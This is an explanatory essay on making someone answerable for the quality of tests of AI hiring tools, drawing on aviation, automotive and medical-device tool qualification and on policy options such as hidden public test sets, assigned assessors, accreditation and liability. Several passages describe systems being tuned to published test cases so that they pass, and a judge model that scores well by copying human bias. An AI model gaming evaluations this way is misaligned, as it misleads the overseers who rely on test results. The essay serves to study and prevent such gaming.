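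After launch, the company has to act on signs that the result was wrong, such as PIP's suspiciously small purchases of silicone. For an employer, such signs might include a sudden fall in the share of women it shortlists, or several complaints from applicants with foreign degrees. Rerunning the original test suite is not an adequate response to those complaints if the suite includes no applicants with foreign degrees. The company should investigate the complaints directly, pause the feature if the risk is serious, and record who made the decision and why.

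These steps are less useful where the law does not require fault. An employer can check a screener carefully and still lose a disparate-impact case. But the check may reveal the problem before anyone sues, and it could help the employer recover some of its loss from the vendor.

### Can small firms do this?

A small firm could object that it buys a ready-made test because it has no statistician, and that vendors may refuse to show it how their products work. Wright and colleagues note that employers and the auditors they hire typically lack direct access to a vendor's training data and internal systems. If the law expects every small business to investigate its suppliers, many may give up useful software or buy from the largest vendor because its name seems safe.

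A company can run many checks without access to the vendor's systems. Suppose a CV screener makes a less favourable decision for a woman than for a man with an otherwise identical CV in 5% of cases. If the company tests 60 suitable pairs of CVs, it has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such difference (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An employee could prepare the CVs without understanding the model. One difference would not show how common the problem is, but it would give the company reason to ask questions before relying on the vendor's passing result.

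The objection is more convincing for the judge model's overall accuracy, because the vendor may be the only one with enough expert-scored examples to measure it. A small firm can still ask for that evidence and keep the reply. If the vendor refuses, the firm can choose another supplier or have a recruiter read the applications that the screener rejects. This would reduce the savings from automation, but the rejected applicants cannot make these checks themselves.

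What counts as reasonable should also depend on what a firm could realistically know. An employer that hires accountants and gets 20 applicants a year can read a pooled audit and notice that it covers only warehouse jobs. But it would be unfair to blame that employer for missing a 10-point difference in selection rates among so few applicants.

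## How do aviation, car and medical device rules treat unreliable test tools?

Manufacturers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long checked their products with software that can itself be wrong. They deal with this through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be trusted for a stated use before its output counts as safety evidence. Vendors often do much of this work, but the company that relies on the tool remains responsible for it.

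### Aircraft

Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA, and use a companion document, DO-330, for tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises them as an acceptable way, but not the only one, to meet its rules. The EU's aviation regulator has closely matching guidance.

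A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into instructions for a computer, usually doesn't need qualification because engineers test the finished program anyway.

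The amount of work needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool could get wrong and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be. Software level A is the most critical, and tool qualification level (TQL) 1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the developer uses the tool to skip other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
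| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, puts its own suite in the last row, so the suite needs only TQL-5 even for the most critical software. But a vendor can't settle the level for every customer. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that the last two rows differ only in what the developer claims on the basis of the tool's results. If an airline supplier drops a later round of tests because the tool found nothing, the same product can move from TQL-5 to TQL-4.

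DO-178C allows a tool that could hide a fatal error to be qualified at TQL-5, the lowest level, because it also requires several layers of checking, and another layer should catch what the tool misses. A CV screener that goes on sale after one preset test has no such protection, so it would be a mistake to copy aviation's low level without the other layers.

#### Who does the work

DO-330 divides the work on a commercial tool between its vendor and its user. The vendor develops the tool and tests it against the vendor's own requirements. The user decides whether the tool needs qualification, adds any requirements specific to the project, and validates the tool in the setting where it will run. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *DO-330/ED-215 Developer* (2018) adds that the vendor should tell users which objectives its work leaves unmet.

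The FAA holds the applicant, the company seeking approval, responsible for carrying out the planned work and producing the evidence. A tool qualifies only for use on a specific system, so the applicant can't inherit another customer's qualification, but it can reuse much of the evidence. If the applicant only moves the tool to a new computer, it can assess the change itself. If the vendor changes the tool, someone has to work out which tests to repeat.

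At TQL-5, the user can qualify a tool without any records of how the vendor built it. This would suit a small staffing firm whose cloud platform vendor won't share internal documents. Pothon notes that one objective could still be difficult to meet, because the user has to consider the tool's known problems and the vendor may be the only one who knows them.

Drone developers have complained that qualification discourages companies from using helpful tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replies that most tools need only TQL-5. This answer is reasonable for tools that check a product, but less so for tools that generate its code, because qualifying them can take almost as much work as the aircraft software.

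### Cars

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, a company first identifies the particular job it wants a tool to do. It then asks whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the car or hide one, and how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch that error. The answers determine the "tool confidence level" (TCL). Despite its name, a high level means that the company needs strong evidence before trusting the tool.

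| Could the tool introduce or hide a fault? | Confidence that someone or something would catch the tool's error | Result | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Needed |

Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* applies this method to Reactis, the company's own test tool. If Reactis reports an error that doesn't exist, an engineer will probably investigate and discover the mistake, so false alarms are TCL1. Missed errors are TCL3, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. The company also lists ways customers could misuse the tool, such as limiting the test inputs so tightly that some real situations are never tested. Reactis can rarely detect this. The staffing firm would have the same problem if its 200 preset cases included nobody with a career break.

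Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes four ways to qualify a tool. The company can show that the tool has worked well in comparable projects, evaluate how the vendor developed it, test it for the intended job, or choose one that the vendor built to a recognised safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most safety-critical car systems, ISO 26262 recommends the last two more strongly than the first two.

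A company can also avoid having to qualify a tool by adding checks around it. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, analysed 37 tools in a real automotive project and found that 11 needed qualification. After the project added mostly simple checks, such as having someone inspect a log file, only one still did. The analysis took about two days per tool.

The result shows how much paperwork a few extra checks can save, but Slotosch and colleagues did not measure whether the checks caught more faults. Most of the researchers worked for Validas, which developed software for this kind of analysis. The lower level is also justified only while someone keeps doing the checks. If the engineer stops reading the log file after a month, the tool is as risky as before.

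#### Vendors' kits and certificates

Vendors of car-software tools often sell qualification kits with test cases, documents and instructions. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) estimates that a good kit can reduce qualification work by a factor of 10 to 100. A kit for a tool that checks code against programming rules should contain thousands of tests. Customers should be able to add their own cases and repeat any test without the kit.

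Even with such a kit, the company has to validate the tool in its own environment, with the exact settings it will use in production. The German industry association ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016) also lets vendors supply analyses and test suites but leaves the user responsible for using the tool appropriately.

Bagnara calls claims about "certified tools" a "marketing hoax" and predicts that expert witnesses would discredit them in court. Bagnara has a commercial interest as chief technology officer of a company that sells code-checking tools, but the reasoning is sound. A certificate issued before the customer has chosen the tool's settings can't show that the tool works with those settings.

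### Medical device factories

US rules require medical device manufacturers to validate software that they use in production or quality management. The Food and Drug Administration's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026) explains how to do this and also covers AI tools. The guidance itself is not binding, and it doesn't cover validating software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs.

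The manufacturer first states what it will use each feature for, then considers how the feature could foreseeably fail. If a failure could cause a quality problem that endangers patients, the feature has a "high process risk" and needs stronger evidence, such as detailed tests with a recorded result for each case.

The FDA treats software features as high-risk when they decide whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review. In one of its examples, software orders materials for a factory and a qualified person checks them before use. The risk isn't high, because that person should reject the wrong material. In the next example, the software also checks the materials and nobody reviews them before use, so the risk is high. If the same approach applied to hiring, a judge model that approves a CV screener's outputs without a recruiter reading them would be high-risk.

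A manufacturer can start with the vendor's own validation, which may be enough for some lower-risk features. The FDA accepts that customers often can't inspect a software vendor and suggests reviewing other evidence, including the vendor's certificates and SOC reports. The allegations against Delve are a good reason to read such reports closely. The manufacturer is still responsible for deciding what evidence is enough. Its records should show the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems and who did the work.

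### Testing laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers businesses that sell test results rather than tools. Before using a standard method, a laboratory must verify that it can perform the method properly. It must fully validate any method that it has developed itself, has modified or plans to use outside the intended scope. If it changes a validated method in a way that affects the original validation, it must validate the method again.

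The laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except information from the customer, which it must identify as such. If the customer supplied the sample, the report must say that the results apply to the sample as received. A governance-software vendor following this standard would have to tell readers that a fairness score of 0.92 describes only the file the customer uploaded.

The standard binds laboratories that seek accreditation or agree to follow it, and AI test vendors generally don't have to do either. But a vendor that picks the test cases, runs the judge model on its own servers and issues the report does much the same job as a laboratory, so it would be reasonable to expect it to validate its method. A vendor that only sells software is more like the makers of aircraft and car tools.

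### Qualifying the judge model in the CV-screening example

The staffing firm could borrow ISO 26262's method, though the standard doesn't apply to hiring. Suppose a judge model checks whether each of the screener's scores is reasonable, given the CV, the job description and the screener's explanation. Recruiters look only at the outputs the judge flags. The firm also uses the judge's comments to improve the screener.

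The firm should first write down the judge's exact version and instructions, the kinds of jobs it will cover, and the human checks it will replace. The firm can then list the possible errors. The ratings below are judgements, and another assessor might rate some differently.

| Judge model's error | What would catch it | Chance of catching it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a bad score | Nothing, because nobody reads outputs that pass | Low | TCL3 |
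| Misses bad scores more often for one group | Nothing, unless the firm compares groups | Low | TCL3 |
| Flags a good score | A recruiter reads every flagged output | High | TCL1 |
| Gives advice that makes the screener worse | A retest, but with the same judge | Low | TCL3 |
| Becomes more lenient after an update | Rerunning a few old cases with known answers | Medium | TCL2 |
| Returns no verdict, and the software records a pass | An automatic count of missing verdicts | High | TCL1 |

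#### Would extra checks be enough?

The firm could avoid qualifying the judge by having recruiters read every output, but then it would hardly need a judge. Rereading a random 5% of the passes takes less time but catches far fewer errors. If the judge has passed 20 bad scores, the recruiters have only a 64% chance of finding even one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The firm should not assume that adding a second judge model lowers the risk to TCL1, because judge models often make the same mistakes, as the earlier evidence on correlated errors shows. ZVEI accepts a similar arrangement for tools that write car software because two independent code generators are unlikely to make the same mistake. Even for ordinary tools, though, Slotosch and colleagues warn about shared components.

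#### What evidence would the firm need?

The most direct evidence is a sample of real outputs that experienced recruiters have labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the firm wants 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 10% of bad scores, the sample needs at least 29 bad scores, and the judge has to catch them all. A judge that missed 10% of bad scores would catch all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. If 2% of the screener's outputs are bad, the recruiters would have to label about 1,450 outputs to find 29 bad ones.

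Planting faults is much quicker. The firm can take reasonable outputs and lower a qualified applicant's score, ignore a foreign degree or treat a career break as a lack of experience. Invented faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the firm should use them for most of the testing and use a smaller labelled sample to check that the planted faults are realistic.

The firm also needs error rates by group. If it plants four types of fault and wants 29 examples of each for both men and women, it needs 232 cases. If the judge catches 27 of 29 faults, it has missed only 7% of them, but the sample is so small that the firm can't rule out with 95% confidence a true miss rate of 20%. To see whether the judge is biased, the firm can give it pairs of identical faulty outputs in which only the applicant's sex differs.

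False alarms deserve some attention even though they are TCL1. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the judge flags 18 of those along with 5% of the good ones. The recruiters receive 67 alerts, 49 of them false. They may start dismissing alerts without reading them properly, and then the high chance of catching a false alarm no longer applies.

The firm should rerun the labelled cases whenever the judge model changes, and whenever it edits the judge's instructions or starts screening for a different kind of job. Bagnara points out that changing a single compiler setting can make a code checker analyse the wrong version of a program. Rewording the judge's instructions could have equally surprising effects. If the platform can replace the model without telling customers, the firm won't know when to retest, so it needs a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

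#### Starting with more human checks

Pothon describes a gradual approach for aviation that would work well here. A company first uses the tool alongside its existing checks and records the results. It can later drop a check if the record shows that the check isn't finding anything. The staffing firm could have recruiters read every output for the first three months, then read fewer if they rarely find a bad score that the judge passed. This costs more at first, but the evidence comes from real applicants.

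A vendor could supply many of the labelled cases and publish the judge's error rates, as vendors of car tools do in their kits. The staffing firm would then add cases from its own customers' jobs. It would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, because the vendor can't know which human checks the firm plans to drop.

### Where the comparison weakens

A tool that checks car software against programming rules has a precise specification, so the person writing a test for it can usually know in advance whether a piece of code breaks a rule. Recruiters, however, may reasonably disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview, so the labels used to qualify a judge model will contain mistakes and matters of opinion.

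Suppose the recruiters' labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with only 90% of them. A judge that is also right 90% of the time would agree with 82% if its mistakes were independent of the recruiters' (0.81 when both are right, plus 0.01 when both are wrong). But a judge that had learned to copy the recruiters' mistakes, such as undervaluing foreign degrees, would agree with 100%, so the most biased judge could get the best result.

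This is a serious problem for any qualification that relies only on human labels, but it matters less for faults with a known answer. You don't need a recruiter's opinion to see that two CVs differing only in the applicant's sex should get the same score, or that an explanation cites a qualification the applicant never listed. The firm could qualify the judge for those narrower tasks and let people decide who would be good at the job.

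Model Engineering Solutions, a consultancy, says that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, requires confidence in the tools companies use to develop AI, and recommends the ISO 26262 method for establishing that confidence. Its examples include data-labelling tools, which also depend on people's judgement.

Another difference is who reviews the qualification. An aircraft developer submits its plans for qualifying tools to the authority that approves the aircraft. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists independent auditors and an agreed standard among the normal conditions of aerospace certification, and finds that AI audits often lack them. Under the AI Act's internal control, the staffing firm would rate its own judge model, so it could write "high" in every row of the table without anyone outside the firm noticing before launch.

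## What changes would make someone answerable for the quality of tests?

A staffing firm that relies on a poor test answers to regulators for the result. The test vendor usually answers only to the firm, and only up to the limit set in their contract. Researchers, legislators and insurers have proposed six kinds of change that would give someone else a reason to care whether the test works.

| Change | Who would answer | To whom | For what |
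|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | The test vendor | Regulators and customers | False or missing information about the test |
| Assigned assessors | The assessor | The body that assigns and checks the work | Careless or biased assessments |
| Hidden public tests | The public body that runs them | The government that funds it | Poor or outdated test cases |
| Accreditation | The assessor or vendor | The accreditation body | Incompetence, conflicts of interest and unsound methods |
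| Legal duties and liability | The test vendor | Regulators, customers and injured people | Carelessly made tests and the harm they cause |
| Insurance tied to a standard | The insurer | The company that bought the policy | Losses that the policy covers |

Only direct liability would give an injured person a claim against the vendor. The other changes could still prevent harm by making bad tests easier to detect or less profitable to sell.

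### Compulsory disclosure

A law could require vendors to publish a data sheet with every test suite. The sheet could cover the same things as a useful supply agreement, such as where the test cases came from and the suite's known gaps. For the platform's 200 preset CVs, it should also give the judge model's error rates separately for men and women. It should state whether the platform sells the model under test, and what else the platform earns from customers who pass.

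The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise says that evaluators of language models should explain what a test is for and where its results apply. A line such as "does not compare applicants' scores by sex" would warn the staffing firm not to treat a pass as evidence about discrimination.

Disclosure would also help anyone who later sued, since a specific false statement is a much better basis for a claim than a weak test. If a vendor published that its test "catches 90% of faulty explanations" after measuring 50%, a court could verify that the statement was false.

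A vendor could honestly disclose that its test is poor and still sell it to customers who only want a report. Readers may also struggle to understand the disclosure, as with New York's bias audits, which left unclear whose applicants they covered. A regulator would have to set the format for disclosures and sometimes check them against the vendor's own records.

Vendors can object that publishing test cases lets developers train their models on them. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising the Canadian post, describes a compromise called "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold details that would contaminate later tests or help someone misuse a model. The platform could publish ten sample CVs and describe the other 190, which regulators could see on request.

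*Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, raises another objection, that companies may examine themselves less rigorously if they expect outsiders to see the results. Workday's lawyers had good reason to keep its bias tests confidential, and a company that had to publish every failure might look for fewer. A disclosure law could avoid most of this problem by covering the vendor's test suite but not individual customers' scores.

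This would probably take the least work of the six changes. A vendor that has already validated its suite only has to write down what it knows. The AI Office could start without new legislation by adding the data sheet to its voluntary contract terms for suppliers.

### Assessors whom the company does not choose

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, set out a detailed plan for separating the assessor from the company that pays. It would work roughly like this:

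1. A designation body decides which assessors are qualified for which kinds of work.
2. Companies that need an assessment pay into a common fund.
3. The fund's administrator selects an assessor, considering competence before price. The company can object to a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The assessor writes a test plan in advance, and the fund pays for carrying it out, whatever the result.
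5. The designation body reviews some finished assessments, including a random selection. An assessor with unsupported conclusions has to redo the work at its own expense, and repeated failures can cost it its status.

The plan borrows from several existing schemes, some of which are less similar to it than they seem. US public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, but the companies still choose and pay those auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer model because it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense.

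The best evidence for assigned assessors is still the Gujarat pollution experiment, though it did not involve software. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence about alternative payment models and recommend urgent research, but they do not endorse any particular model.

Repeat checks need to be fairly frequent. Suppose an assessor writes 100 reports a year, ten of them are seriously wrong, and rechecking a bad report always exposes it. Rechecking five reports at random would have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and rechecking 20 would have a 90% chance. The reviewers should also use a different kind of judge model from the assessor's, since similar models tend to miss the same faults.

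#### Rules on independence

In their proposal for auditing leading AI developers, Brundage and colleagues list more specific safeguards:

- Lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- No single client provides a large part of the audit firm's income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, though the researchers suspect that AI may need a higher one because there are so few leading developers.
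- Audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting.
- People who move between an audit firm and a company it audits first observe a cooling-off period.
- Payment never depends on the result.

The income limit was designed for auditors with a few powerful clients, and it would do little to reduce a vendor's incentive to please many small customers. The invented vendor from earlier had 100 customers who each paid €10,000, so each provided 1% of its income. It would stay well under a 10% limit, yet it would lose 40% of its income if a strict test drove away 40 customers.

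#### Access to the system

An assessor also needs the means to run a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, funding and model access needed to run it. Across the 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes that it studied, evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise, for example, Kenyan researchers created tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published documents do not show them running any models.

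These were not legal compliance tests, and the researchers worked from public documents, so they couldn't determine how often poor access leads to a wrong result. But an assessor examining the CV screener could easily depend on other companies in a similar way. It might need the cloud company's servers and another company's language model, and either company could restrict how it uses them. Adan and colleagues count free credits from a provider as only partial control. An assessment fund should therefore pay for secure access that lasts long enough to repeat the test.

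Kalkar and colleagues would also let assessors report "insufficient evidence", so that a company could not pass by withholding records. They would have an independent arbitrator settle disputes about access. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm and failed to give state auditors complete information on time.

#### Who would pay

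If an assessment cost €20,000 and the fund repeated one in five, the average cost would be €24,000 per system. That is 0.6% of annual sales for a staffing firm that makes €4 million, but 16% for a start-up that makes €150,000. Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale of fees and would require outside assessment only where the risk justifies it. A language model might need one for screening applicants but would not need one for drafting emails. Kalkar and colleagues work for AI evaluation organisations, which could benefit from a compulsory fund.

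A common fund could also make small assessors more independent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many of them risk becoming financially dependent on the AI companies they assess.

### Hidden test cases held by a public body

eClinicalWorks could prepare its software for 16 drug codes because it knew which codes the test would use. A public body could prevent this by keeping its test cases secret and replacing some of them regularly.

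The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme of this kind in July 2026. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes an isolated environment where the institute tests AI models on data their developers have not seen, using common metrics and scoring. The results will be public, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The initial tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme can't yet be used to assess a CV screener.

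SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, uses several techniques that a public body could copy. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' results on that set with their results on tasks it has shared. It also plants distinctive strings of text in its tests to detect leaks.

A public body could randomly divide 400 CVs into two sets and publish only one. If a screener then handled 98% of the published CVs correctly but only 85% of the hidden ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would probably have tuned the screener to the published set, deliberately or not.

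SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, which stops them from fixing their systems' answers to individual questions. But a staffing firm couldn't work out what to repair from a score of 85%. The public body could say that the screener did badly on foreign qualifications without revealing the CVs.

It would also have to limit repeat attempts, because if a developer submits many versions of a screener, one will probably pass by luck, as in the earlier example of ten versions.

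#### The AI Act's testing centres

Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate "testing support structures". These centres will test AI systems when authorities ask, give technical advice and develop new methods of analysis. They could build one hidden collection of CVs and share it with authorities in all 27 member states. But the Act doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require providers to pass a public test before launch.

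A body that can run a test well may not know what to test. Adan and colleagues use the EU AI Office's role in the joint exercises as an example of a body running tests that others designed. To decide what to test in AI hiring tools, a centre would need recruiters and discrimination lawyers as well as engineers, and would have to update its test cases as jobs and CVs changed. Regulators could reasonably object that they have neither the staff nor the budget for this.

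A public test could weaken accountability if companies treated a pass as official approval. The staffing firm would blame the government's test instead of the vendor's, and an injured person might find a public body harder to sue than a company. Authorities would do better to use hidden test cases to find violations than to use them to certify systems as safe.

### Accreditation

Accreditation means that an outside body checks whether an assessor is competent and independent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for accrediting organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, usually against ISO/IEC 42001. It should make those certificates more trustworthy, but they concern a company's policies and procedures rather than the quality of a particular test. The standard also does not cover a vendor that only sells the test suite.

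AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, deals more directly with testing. METR, RAND, Transluce and other research and testing organisations founded the forum in December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, such as adequate access, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and the evaluator's control over its methods and conclusions. The European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

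SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, says it asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters and states in its public report if its access was inadequate. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavourable. This is SecureBio's own account, and no outside body has to confirm it before SecureBio can say that it follows AEF-1.

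An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still use a poor test, so Kalkar and colleagues want to assess methods as well as people. They suggest borrowing a practice from forensic science, where laboratories analyse samples whose correct results the organiser already knows. Where possible, the organiser would hide these samples among ordinary work. An accreditation body could pose as a customer, submit a CV screener that ignores foreign degrees and see whether the vendor's suite detects the fault.

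Accreditation should also specify what kind of system the test suits, since competence with chatbots doesn't imply competence with hiring software. It should cover the complete product as well as the model. Davis and colleagues cite research in which over 57% of measures for evaluating responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

#### Would accreditation work?

Past experience is discouraging, since the Gujarat auditors had licences and TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it inspected PIP. Official status does little good if nobody checks the quality of the work or is willing to withdraw the status.

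Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. A similar proposal for the EU, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), would have set up a group to approve outside evaluators of general-purpose models and audit their methods and results.

American states have started to build such systems. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency can designate qualified verification organisations, but no AI company has to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete. That condition is useful because an AI test can go out of date within months.

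### Legal duties and liability for vendors

The EU could remove much of the uncertainty about test vendors by changing a few words in the AI Act. Article 25(4) could expressly cover tools "used to test" a high-risk system, and the definition of "operator" could include the companies that supply them. Authorities could then fine a vendor that refused to explain its test. The EU could also require vendors to have evidence that their suites are suitable for each use they advertise, as careful vendors should already.

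The European Product Act, a wider reform of product law, offers another opportunity. It comprises reviews of the Commission's general rules on product approval, market surveillance and standardisation, which the Commission planned for 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The market surveillance review could settle whether an authority can demand a vendor's internal study of its judge model. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the three sets of rules in parallel.

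*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission's October proposal would require more transparency and accountability in the standardisation system. The proposal would also allow more use of technical specifications written outside the official European standards bodies, subject to safeguards. This might give providers an agreed test for hiring software sooner. But if a private group wrote the specification, the EU would need to decide who was responsible for errors and who had to correct them. EUbusiness' account mentions no new duties for test vendors.

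#### Sharing the cost of harm

Legislators could go further and make vendors pay for part of the damage when a carelessly made test contributes to it. Suppose the staffing firm loses €200,000 and a court finds the vendor 30% responsible, the share that the New Jersey jury assigned to the blood bank association. The vendor would owe €60,000, but a contract that caps its liability at a year's fees might reduce that to €10,000. The rule would therefore have to override such caps, at least for customers with little power to negotiate.

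Some American proposals would make assessors less answerable. Kalkar and colleagues describe a June 2026 federal draft on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It would protect licensed verification organisations from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Connecticut has separately created a pilot programme that lets companies that pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. If a legislature combined these rules, a careless assessment could help a company defend itself, while the victim would have no claim against the assessor.

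Vendors and assessors have a fair argument for some protection, because full liability could reduce testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

### Insurance tied to a standard

An insurer that covers harm from AI systems loses money if it relies on a weak test, so it has a financial reason to demand a good one. A vendor with a low liability cap may lack that reason. The insurer could require a company to pass certain tests before selling it a policy, charge less for better results, and update the tests when claims reveal a new fault.

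The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, is trying to build a system that combines AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, with audits and insurance. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, regard insurers as natural customers for auditors because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. This reasoning is sound only if the insurer has to pay for the harm in question.

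Insurance seems unlikely to make anyone answerable for the quality of discrimination tests in hiring. If a CV screener wrongly rejects 300 people and none of them finds out, the insurer pays nothing. It may insist on excellent tests for data leaks, which often lead to expensive claims, and largely ignore discrimination. Insurers can also exclude risks that they find hard to price. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI-related risks.

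#### When one company writes the standard and sells the cover

A company that sells insurance can earn more by making its standard easier to meet, especially if another company pays the claims. Suppose each policy costs €6,000 a year and the seller keeps a 15% commission, or €900. If 100 companies meet a strict standard, an easier one might let in 30 more, each with a 10% annual chance of a €200,000 claim.

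The extra policies would bring the seller €27,000 a year in commission. If it paid none of the claims, it would profit from the easier standard, at least until the insurer noticed the losses and ended the arrangement. If it had to pay 20% of each claim, its expected cost would be €120,000 (30 × 0.10 × €200,000 × 0.20), so it would do much better to keep the strict standard.

Anyone relying on an insurance-backed certificate should ask who pays the claims. A separate committee could control the standard, and the insurer could publish how often certified companies make claims and for what. These safeguards would not help with harms that never lead to a claim, so insurance can't replace a regulator's own tests.

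### Finding enough assessors

Regulators would struggle to introduce all of this at once. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet, including the designation body, the fund administrator and the organisations that would validate test methods. They recommend adding requirements gradually as the methods improve.

Staff may be scarcer than money. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, and few of them are likely to be experts on recruitment. Assessing 2,000 providers of hiring software in a year would take about 133 full-time assessors, if each provider needed three weeks of an assessor's time and each assessor worked 45 weeks. Repeating one assessment in five would raise the number to 160.

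Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, wants legislators to set deadlines for products that need outside certification only after checking whether enough assessment bodies will be available. The request is reasonable, because a company that can't find an assessor has to delay its product however good it is, and a regulator under pressure to clear a backlog may approve assessors who aren't ready.

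Compliance would be easier for small firms if vendors did more of the validation, as vendors of car-software tools do with their qualification kits. A vendor that spent €200,000 validating a test suite for hiring systems could spread the cost over 100 customers at €2,000 each.
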